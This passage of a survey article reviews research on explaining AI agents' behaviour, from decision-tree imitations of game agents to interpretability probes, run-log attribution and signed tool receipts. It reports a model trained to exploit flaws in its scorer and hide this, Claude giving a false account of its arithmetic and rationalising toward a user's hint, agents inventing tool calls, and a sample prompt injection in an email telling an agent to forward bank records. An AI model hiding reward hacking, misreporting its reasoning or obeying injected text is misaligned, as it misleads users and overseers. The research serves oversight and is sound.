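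The researchers describe this method as needing only observations of an agent's behaviour. But an ordinary log of past behaviour might not be enough, because they fit the tree with DAgger, which also collects the agent's choices in situations that the tree reaches.

They tested it mainly in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed one of three hand-written policies, so the researchers knew the real reason for every move. "Rescue" agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, "search" agents explored every room first, and "fixed" agents followed a set route and ignored everything else. GPT-4 explained the agents' moves using the decision path, a sample of the agent's moves, or neither. An expert checked by hand whether each explanation identified the right strategy. The table gives the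 percentage that did. In the ambiguous situations, the agent's move fitted both searching and rescuing.

| Policy and situation | Decision path | Sample of moves | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Search, distant goal | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed route | 80 | 5 | 0 |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission was trying to rescue people. This worked well when the assumption was true and failed completely when it wasn't. The path gave the model information about this particular agent that it could not get from common sense.

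The path omitted some information, though. For search agents with a distant goal, the explanations gave the right destination only 25% of the time. The path also covers only the current decision. When a rescue agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted the following action correctly 40% of the time from the path, compared with 75% from the sample of moves. Correct predictions also didn't always mean that GPT-4 understood the agent. For the fixed route, it predicted 65% of the next actions from the sample of moves but never identified the reason.

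In the user study, 29 university students watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with the path explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on a sample of moves, or a plain list of the rules on the path. The appendix gives odds ratios of 14.2, 18.1 and 4.0 for these three comparisons. With an odds ratio of 14.2, a 25% chance of a correct prediction would rise to about 83%. The main text gives the same three numbers for different comparisons, so the direction of the results is more certain than their size. The students did about as well with the path explanations as with an expert's explanations, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

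The students' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They preferred the path explanations to the plain list of rules, and the expert's explanations to the path explanations. But they didn't significantly prefer the path explanations to those based on a sample of moves, even though the sample-based explanations had helped them much less. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent.

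The path explanations also contained fewer hallucinations than the others. The passages students marked as hallucinations did not significantly match the real ones, so the researchers conclude that people can't reliably spot hallucinations in such explanations. This may be true, but the estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a standard error compatible with values from about 0.3 to 10.

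A bigger limitation is that the results may not carry over to neural networks. The accuracy tests used hand-written rules, which are the easiest kind of policy for a decision tree to copy. A trained network may act on patterns that no small tree can capture, and the method can't yet handle images. Zhang, Guo and colleagues accept that the explanation is not guaranteed to match the agent's real decision process, but argue that a rough account can still be useful.

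### Guessing Ms. Pac-Man's goal

Researchers often test an explanation without involving people. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to remove whatever the explanation marks as important and check whether the agent does much worse. This shows whether the marked features matter, but not whether a person would draw the right conclusion from them. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes giving people tasks with a right answer, such as predicting an agent's next action or its goal for the next few actions.

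Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game screen and an explanation, and had to choose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

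| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal. The description of expected rewards worked well only for the agent that was trying to die, probably because it was the only one expecting negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. The comparison is a little unfair to the saliency map and the description of the next action, which are meant to explain a single move. But someone debugging an agent often needs to know its goal, and people learned more from watching the agent in a similar situation than from any of the other explanations.

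People's confidence was often misleading. Those who felt very confident after reading about the agent's next action were right only 20.8% of the time, though with the video, confidence and accuracy mostly rose together. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, one of reward decomposition and one of counterfactual images, also found that people performed poorly despite high confidence. They cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Many claims that an explanation is helpful have therefore not been tested with users, and users' opinions alone would not be strong evidence.

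### Testing each claim on the agent

Language models can make weak explanations sound convincing. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents in Crafter, a survival game where players gather materials and make tools. One agent sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided fighting. A language model then explained their behaviour using several tools, including SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values.

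The researchers scored each explanation by having another language model derive five predictions from it about how the agent would act if the situation changed in a particular way. They then made each change and ran the agent to check the prediction. The explanations scored 0.14 out of 1 without the tools and 0.17 with them, although those made with the tools scored 0.99 for fluency. Most of what the tools added was therefore either lost or wrong to begin with.

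Kim and colleagues next had the language model break its draft into separate claims and test the doubtful ones on the agent. Suppose a draft claims that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. The model can remove the iron and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim is probably wrong, and the model drops or rewrites it. This raised the score to 0.46, compared with 0.18 when the model only reflected on its draft, so the improvement came from the tests. Reviewing a plan is also less effective when the reviewer has no independent way to check the facts.

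A score of 0.46 still means that more than half the predictions failed. The comparison may also favour the new method, because the score relies on the same kind of edit that the method uses to test its claims. Testing used about 2.6 times as many tokens. No people took part, so it is unclear how much the better explanations would help a user.

Kim and colleagues also tried the easier case of ordinary classifiers, such as one that predicts diabetes. The language model with no tools scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, and beat every method that used explanation tools. It could rely on common knowledge, such as the link between high blood glucose and diabetes, which happened to match the classifier's behaviour. An explanation can therefore pass such a test without containing any information about the system it describes, as long as that system behaves as people expect.

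### When the coin moves

An explanation that fits all of an agent's past behaviour may be wrong when the agent behaves unexpectedly, which is when agents cause most trouble. Suppose someone had fitted a decision tree to the CoinRun agent's moves during training. The coin was always beside the right-hand wall, so a tree that used the coin's position would have matched the agent's moves as well as one that used the wall's. Shapley values that average over the situations the agent has visited could likewise divide the credit between coin and wall, as they did between the nurse and the corridor lights. Either the coin-based tree or the Shapley values could have persuaded an engineer that the agent was going for the coin.

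Nothing ensures that an imitation of the agent stays accurate in situations its examples don't cover, and a correlation can break when the surroundings change. Running the agent in altered situations gives better evidence, because the result is the agent's own behaviour. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and found that the agent had not learned to seek it. But someone has to think of the right change to test, and that is harder in a hospital ward, where far more things can change than in a level of CoinRun.

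## What do measurements inside the network reveal?

Experiments on an agent's behaviour depend on someone thinking of the right change to make, such as moving the coin. A researcher with access to the network can also look at the numbers it computes while making a decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers what a network represents and how it produces its outputs.

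### From numbers to features

When a network processes a word or part of an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A network has more concepts to represent than a layer has numbers, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call each of these patterns a feature.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping patterns. It works like this:

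1. Researchers record the activations $x$ while the model processes a large number of inputs.
2. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns $d_i$ and rebuilds each $x$ as a sum of them, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$, where $a_i \ge 0$ is the strength of pattern $i$ and $b$ is a constant.
3. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many patterns at once, so most strengths end up at zero.
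4. Someone looks at the inputs where a pattern is strongest and names it after what they have in common.

A feature's name describes when the feature is active, but not how it affects the model's output. To test the effect, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to its activations, $x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_i$, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

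### Swapping the activations of two prompts

Activation patching is another way to test for causes. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how a model chooses between calling a tool, such as a program that runs code, and replying in text. The experiments mainly use Qwen3-8B, an open model that begins every tool call with a special marker, so its first output shows its choice.

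Researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers saved the activations from the "write" request, then ran the "discuss" request, replacing its activations at one layer and one position with the saved ones and letting the rest of the network compute from there. They repeated this at different layers. At layer 24, replacing the activations at the end of the prompt produced a tool call every time.

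The researchers took the average difference between the two sets of activations at that point as a "tool-call vector". They tested it in long runs from a telecom test with up to 43 tools. Adding the vector caused a tool call on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of the calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of the decisions. The vector therefore affects real decisions, though less reliably than in the original pairs, which the researchers had selected because the verb made a difference.

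The instructions around the request, especially the template showing how to format a call, already make a tool call the default. The verb "write" mostly leaves that default unchanged, while verbs like "discuss" activate features that suppress the call.

### Familiar names and missing facts

A default that other features suppress also helps explain some hallucinations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found one feature that was active mainly on known names and another that was active mainly on unknown ones, across all four subjects. The unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

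Turning up the unknown-name feature made the smallest model decline almost every question in a set of 100 about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. In one example, turning up the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise said it didn't know. But overall the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger models.

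In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable copy of part of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million such features, and mapped which features influenced which others. They then tested the map by changing features in the original model.

Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in a language model that are active by default whenever a user asks something. A question about which sport Michael Jordan plays also activates features for familiar names, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". An unknown name, Michael Batkin, doesn't suppress them, so the model apologises and declines to answer. When the researchers turned up the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

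The same mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and were suppressing the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the familiar-name features down far enough, the model declined to answer. The familiar name had been enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model lacked the facts to answer correctly.

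The signal that influences when a model answers "I don't know" can therefore track whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has the information to answer. If agents work in the same way, they may be most likely to invent details about subjects on which they have only partial information, such as a well-known company whose refund policy they have no data on.

However, the map is incomplete. Changing the model's answers often took much stronger activations than normally occur. According to the map, turning up the unknown-name features should have made the model decline the question about Jordan, but doing so was not enough.

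### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also compared what a model computes with what it reports. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Another set used a memorised rule to find the last digit: numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

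When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model's calculation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate process. The model's account is a good justification, because the school method does prove that the answer is 95, but it is a false explanation of how the model got there.

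A second example shows the kind of rationalising that researchers can only infer from hint tests. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Its features showed it working backwards from 4 to 0.8, the cosine that would give that answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written steps changed to match. However, the researchers had a good idea of what they would find, and the map did not show why the model used the hint.

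More recent work suggests that models can report accurately on some of their internal activity. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by skybrian (2026) in *A global workspace in language models*, each of these representations is linked to a word and can be active when the model isn't writing that word. If this is right, whether an agent can explain a decision depends partly on whether the cause was in the small set, and the memorised rule about 6 and 9 presumably wasn't.

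### Flagging inventions as the model writes

It is possible to detect a hallucination without understanding how it arose. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activations for the latest piece of text, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

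In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen invented item higher than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The last column shows the share of invented items a probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of true ones. The adjusted probe also makes small changes to the model itself.

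| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adjusted probe | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes work well on subjects they were not trained on, such as medicine and maths. The maths result is more surprising, because a wrong solution may contain no invented name or date. Probes trained only on short answers did noticeably worse on long ones.

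These probes are not yet accurate enough to rely on. If 10 of the 100 people and dates in a report are invented, the adjusted probe would catch about 7 of them and also flag 9 real ones. When Obeso and colleagues made a model stop and abstain whenever the probe's score was too high, the model lost about half its correct answers at thresholds that meaningfully reduced false ones. The probes also don't target false links between real things, such as crediting Karpathy with someone else's paper. The training labels came from another language model with web search, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

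The probes worked almost as well on text written by other models. This makes them more useful, but it also means that much of what they detect is not the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. They may instead be responding to content that any broadly trained model would represent as doubtful.

### A web agent that uses missing buttons

In agents, the same approach can catch a bad action before the software carries it out. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained small classifiers to recognise wrong tool calls from the activations of three open models. The classifiers were right 73% to 86% of the time. A second method, running the agent three times and checking whether its calls agreed, was 94% to 95% accurate but takes longer. The second method's accuracy overstates how well it catches wrong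 calls, because most calls were correct. On one model it missed more than half of the wrong calls and still scored 94%.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to find out why an agent hallucinates. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. Almost a third (32.6%) of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there.

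A probe predicted these inventions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering with a similar probe just as the model began to specify its action corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all the agent's actions, the share of invented ones would fall from about 33% to about 10%.

The researchers still couldn't say what caused the invented actions. Adjusting the best of the many combinations of network parts they tried corrected only 8.9% of them. The information the agent used also varied from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could copy it from its own history, even when the researchers scrambled the list. Patching requires two prompts that differ in one controlled way, like the "write" and "discuss" requests, but two moments in an agent's run almost never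 differ that way. When the researchers tried to create such pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen, the agent invented an action only 38% of the time.

The probe had also partly learned the format of the list. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list, steering lost much of its effect. An engineer who relied on steering as a safeguard might find that a routine software update had weakened it.

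### Why did the gripper close too early?

Features could be especially helpful for robot policies, which can't describe their reasoning in words. Suppose a robot closes its gripper just short of a bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether it misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, look for a feature that means "the gripper will close next" and another that means "the gripper is near the bowl". If the first is active and the second is not, they class the failure as an early decision to close.

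Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. They used a fixed rule to name the autoencoders' features from a list of concepts, such as whether the robot has grasped an object, and counted a name only if it was still right at least 90% of the time in new runs. They then held single features at a high value while OpenVLA ran. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the arm's movement matched the feature's name in at least 92% of steps, up from 25% or less.

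In $\pi_{0.5}$, the same test moved the arm the opposite way. Turning up the feature for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions. The feature clearly affects the arm, but anyone who relied on its name alone to correct the robot would have made its movement worse.

The features worked well as an alarm for OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation. For $\pi_{0.5}$, they caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 3% of successful runs. For the third model, LingBot-VLA, the AUC was only 0.58 on one task and 0.72 on the other, where the alarm could use only the opening frames of each run. Explaining the failures was much harder. A language model turned the record of active features into a short note, which gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a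 third of $\pi_{0.5}$ failures. For a real robot placing a pot and lid on a stove, the note was right for 3 of 8 failures. The researchers attribute these results to the list of concepts, which covered too few stages of each task to tell the failures apart.

### Are the limits temporary?

Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the maps captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also leaves out how the model determines which earlier words to attend to, so it couldn't explain the use of the hint.

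They compare their tools to early microscopes and expect the present limits to guide the design of better ones. Robotics offers some evidence for this optimism. An earlier study had concluded that most features in robot policies were memorised, responding only to a few particular scenes, and that at most one in ten was general. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result came from the method, which averaged all the activations for each camera frame. When they analysed each part of the frame separately, they found many features that generalised to new runs. In OpenVLA, 81–83% of the named features also reappeared when they trained a second autoencoder from a different random start.

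Agents pose a further problem because their decisions can develop over many steps. Aghzal and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text gave no useful features for their web agent. They recommend training autoencoders on agents' runs and building tests where the true cause of a failure is known. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation. These may suit longer decisions better, but Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

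These replies are convincing about coverage and about features that are poorly suited to agents. They are less convincing if the cause of a decision is spread across many parts of the network, as it seemed to be in the web agent. A better tool would then describe the cause more completely, but the description might be too long to use.

All these methods also need the network's activations, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have. The studies of agents and robots therefore used open models, and the language models among them were mostly small. Anthropic itself produced the detailed maps of Claude. The work involved is another obstacle. Probes take little compute to run, but someone has to label their training examples, and the map of Claude 3.5 Haiku needed 30 million features for a model that is now two years old. Some of the work carries over between versions of a model, since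 Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base version of Gemma 2 and could still use them to steer the chat version.

Developers are in the best position to use these tools, especially to check a model before release. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. One habit the model learned from this training was adding a verse about the poem it had just written. A feature representing the scoring system's flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, and turning down this and related features reduced the rate of the habit from about 48% to 12%. But unlike an auditor of a new model, Lindsey and colleagues knew about the hidden goal before they started. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists a 2025 note on having AI agents carry out such audits with interpretability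 tools.

Someone standing next to a robot needs a measurement that can be translated into a reason they recognise. A map of features provided one such reason, "It answered because the name was familiar." "The activations at layer 17 pointed towards an invented action" is not a reason they would recognise, even though steering at that layer fixed most of the web agent's inventions. A nurse could use a warning light driven by that measurement to stop the robot in time, but would not learn which bed it had mistaken for the right one.

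## Can the record of a run show where and why an agent went wrong?

A warning light can let a nurse stop a robot in time, but someone who wants to know which bed it was heading for, and when it went wrong, has to look at what it received and did. Most agents log this information. An LLM planner's log usually contains the instruction, the model's thoughts, each tool call and each result, in order. Researchers call the whole sequence from one run a trajectory. Ordinary software writes the log during the run, which makes it better evidence than the agent's later account. But the log can be far too long to read, so several groups are trying to use software to find the step where a run went wrong.

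### From one decision to thirty

Shapley values and similar methods divide the credit for one output among its inputs. An agent that rebooks a flight might make thirty decisions, and the last one, confirming the booking, might be sensible given a date that the agent misread at step 4. A method that explains only the last decision could correctly show that the date mattered, but not where it came from. Applying the method to all thirty decisions would produce thirty lists of scores without showing how the decisions are connected.

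Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that an explanation of a run has to show why the agent chose each action from those available, given its memory and what its tools had returned. They propose bundling the explanation with evidence from the run and a check on its reliability. In the flight example, the explanation would be that the agent misread the date at step 4. The evidence would be the customer's message and the search with the wrong date, and the check might be to rerun the agent from step 4 with the correct date.

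They compared the two approaches experimentally. Feature attribution worked well on a simple program that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they slightly changed the data, the ranking of the most important words stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical). They then had GPT-5 read the logs of an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini, which had attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks. Without being told the outcomes, GPT-5 flagged six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool.

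The clearest sign of trouble was losing track of the situation, for example by working from an outdated booking detail. GPT-5 flagged this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time (6 of 16), and runs without it 73.5% of the time (25 of 34). These figures are approximate, because the counts add up to 31 successes but the paper elsewhere reports 28. A fault that is easy to see in a log may be unrelated to the run's failure. Runs flagged for faulty tool calls succeeded more often than the others (70% against 57%), perhaps because the agents were attempting more and could recover.

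They then fitted a formula that predicted success from the six flags, and used SHAP to measure how much each flag mattered. Departing from the user's intent mattered most, followed by losing track of the situation. This ranking describes the 50 runs as a group and can't show which step made a particular run fail. The comparison was almost certain to come out this way, because the flags contain no information about steps. The researchers also didn't compare GPT-5's flags with human labels, so their results don't show how accurately a language model can find a fault in a log.

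### Finding the first mistake

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentHallu*. They needed a definition of the step responsible for a wrong result, which is less obvious than it sounds because one mistake usually leads to others. Suppose a café's agent has to order eggs for cakes:

1. It looks up the recipe and correctly notes that each cake needs 3 eggs.
2. It misreads an order for 12 cakes as 21.
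3. It multiplies 3 by 21 and gets 63.
4. It orders 63 eggs.

The café needed 36. If someone corrected step 2 and let the agent continue, it would order 36. Putting the right total into step 3 would also work, as would putting the right quantity into step 4. Step 1 was already correct. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the result right, which is step 2. In symbols,

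$$t^* = \min\,\{\,t : y(\tau) \neq y^{\text{gt}} \ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{\text{gt}}\,\}$$

where $y(\tau)$ is the result of the run, $y^{\text{gt}}$ is the right result, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps carried out again.

The definition works less well when a run contains two independent mistakes. If the agent had also misread the recipe as 4 eggs, correcting step 2 alone would give 48 eggs and correcting step 1 alone would give 63. The earliest single correction that gives 36 is at step 3, even though the agent multiplied correctly there. In practice, Liu and colleagues had people read each run and trace the error back to its source, so the labels are informed judgements about what a rerun would show.

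The test has 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each. The tasks included factual questions, science, maths and the use of software tools. In 443 runs the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer. Liu and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, so the term here covers arithmetic slips and other ordinary mistakes. Ten graduate students labelled the runs using the correct answers and model-written solutions. They initially agreed on which step was responsible 77.9% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

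Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models tested, finding the responsible step in 41.1% of the wrong runs, while guessing would find it in 8.7%. The step was harder to find in longer runs; GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's, but used more than three times as many tokens. The table shows the percentage of responsible steps found for each kind of mistake when the models saw the whole run at once.

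| Kind of mistake | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 64.4 | 57.6 | 44.9 | 10.3 |
| Wrong information from the user | 50.7 | 39.7 | 43.8 | 7.4 |
| Looking things up | 45.1 | 26.8 | 30.5 | 8.8 |
| Planning | 25.4 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| Using tools | 14.6 | 4.9 | 19.4 | 7.2 |

Mistakes in using tools were by far the hardest to find. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on these, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19.4%. The paper's summary wrongly presents the 11.6% average as the best model's score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to track how each tool call changes the situation. Some of these mistakes are also omissions, and an agent that never makes a necessary call leaves no faulty entry in the log.

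These scores probably understate how useful the models would be on ordinary logs. To make the test harder, Liu and colleagues had four of the 13 tested models label every run in advance, and removed the runs on which all four agreed. The models also didn't receive the right answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the annotators' 77.9%. The models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

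Even so, a model of this kind isn't a reliable way to spot a bad run. GPT-5 judged whether a run's answer was wrong with 70.6% accuracy, but labelling every run wrong would have been 63.9% accurate. People disagreed about which step was responsible in more than a fifth of runs, which also suggests that some failures have no single obvious cause.

### Which earlier part led to this action?

An action may need explaining even when the agent has made no mistake, for example when it refuses a request. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,351 runs that ended in an ordinary action, an unsafe action or a refusal. Each run has a label identifying the earlier part mainly responsible for how it ended, such as the user's instruction, a saved memory or a result from a tool. Language models helped write the labels, and people reviewed them. A method has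 to rank all the earlier parts by how much they contributed.

They tried two simple methods, both based on the probability that a language model gives to the final action $y$. One adds the parts $c_1, c_2, \dots$ in order and scores each by how much it raises the probability. The other starts with the whole run up to the action and scores each part by how much removing it lowers the probability:

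$$s_{\text{add}}(c_i) = \ln p(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_i) - \ln p(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

$$s_{\text{remove}}(c_i) = \ln p(y \mid \text{all parts}) - \ln p(y \mid \text{all parts except } c_i)$$

(The researchers also divide the second score by the length of the action, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

Suppose a user asks for a summary of some emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank records. The agent writes a note to forward the records, then does so. The probability that it forwards them is 0.01 after the user's request, 0.40 after the email and 0.50 after the note. The adding method gives the email a score of 3.7 and the note 0.2, correctly ranking the email first. But because the note repeats the instruction, removing the email might lower the probability only to 0.45, while removing the note might lower it to 0.40. The removing method would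 then rank the note first, even though the attack came from the email.

The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled part first.

| Final action | Adding parts | Removing parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The removal method was better overall but did badly on ordinary actions, possibly because later steps often repeat what the user asked for. Both methods did worse when the cause was further back in the record. For unsafe actions, the removal method was right 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action and 36.8% when it came earlier.

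The cause came immediately before the action in 511 of the 1,349 runs scored, so a rule that always blamed the last thing before the action would have been right 37.9% of the time, slightly more often than the adding method. Chen and colleagues present both methods as starting points for others to improve on. Both measure influence on the model that does the scoring, so if that isn't the agent's own model, the ranking may not explain the agent's action.

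### Comparing what the agent did with what it had found out

Someone who didn't build the agent needs more than the number of the step where it went wrong. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns a log into a structured report and then into a short account in plain English. The method splits the task into separate requirements. For each requirement at each step, the report records whether the agent acts as though it has been met, whether the agent's notes support that, and whether any outside evidence does.

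Suppose a customer wants to fly out the day before a conference, so the agent needs the conference's date. If it next searches for flights on 13 May, it is treating the date as settled. The report labels the date requirement "externally grounded" if a web page the agent opened gives the date as 14 May, and "ungrounded" if the date appears nowhere in the log. Other labels cover the opposite failure, where the agent has found the date but carries on as if it hadn't.

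A language model proposes each entry and must cite the part of the log that supports it. Ordinary code discards citations that point to nothing in the log or are of the wrong type, then assigns the labels by fixed rules. The model that writes the final account receives only the report, so it has less opportunity to invent things.

The researchers processed 548 logs from agents answering questions with the help of tools. A person made reference reports by hand for 32 of the logs. On average, the method's reports matched the reference on 81.6% of the requirements, while reports that the same model wrote from a single prompt matched on 6.1%. The scoring was so strict that one wrong citation made an entry wrong, so a report could score zero and still give a reader the gist. But human raters also found all 32 of the method's plain-English accounts at least partly faithful to the log, compared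 with about half of those that the model wrote directly from the log. Of 23 accounts written directly from the log, an automated judge gave 83% a positive overall rating, while people gave one to 22%.

Vineis and colleagues stress that their method can explain only what the log contains. In their results, for example, the match with the human reports was 90.4% for an agent whose log included its tool calls, but 64.4% for one whose log consisted mainly of its reasoning, though the second figure comes from just eight runs.

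Another weakness of the method is that it accepts the agent's own notes as evidence. If the agent writes that the conference is on 14 May and the date appears nowhere else, the report labels the date "self grounded" and counts this as agreement between behaviour and evidence, even though the agent could have made the date up. A careful reader can tell from the label that no outside evidence supported the date, but would still want records that the model can't write.

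### Receipts for tool calls

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime, the software that carries out a model's tool calls, makes a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts such as the senders of emails, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. The runtime signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt.

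If an agent reports five emails from Alice but the receipt records three, the software flags the claim. The software also flags a claim to have searched a calendar if there is no receipt for the search. An agent whose download tool failed could still invent the file, but it couldn't produce a receipt for a successful download.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 made-up agent responses, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. It caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. Asking the model twice and comparing its answers caught 45% and wrongly flagged 12%. Checking the receipts added about 12 milliseconds per response. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. A missing receipt should expose every invented call, but Basu doesn't explain why 5.8% got through. The system was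 also designed to catch these types of error, so it would probably do less well on an agent's real mistakes.

The system has more trouble with inferences. "Alice is worried about the deadline" may be a reasonable reading of her emails, but no tool returned it as a fact. Basu asks the model to label each claim by type, such as a direct result or an inference, which models did between 85% and 92% of the time. This part of the check again depends on the model's own report. Receipts also don't show whether a tool returned the right data or whether the agent reasoned well from it.

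The signature also doesn't cover the whole receipt. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate it, but the published formula signs only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count or the key facts without invalidating the signature, though comparing the original output with its hash would reveal the change. The model can't access the stored receipts, but the company that runs the agent can, and it also holds the signing key.

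### A flight recorder for robots

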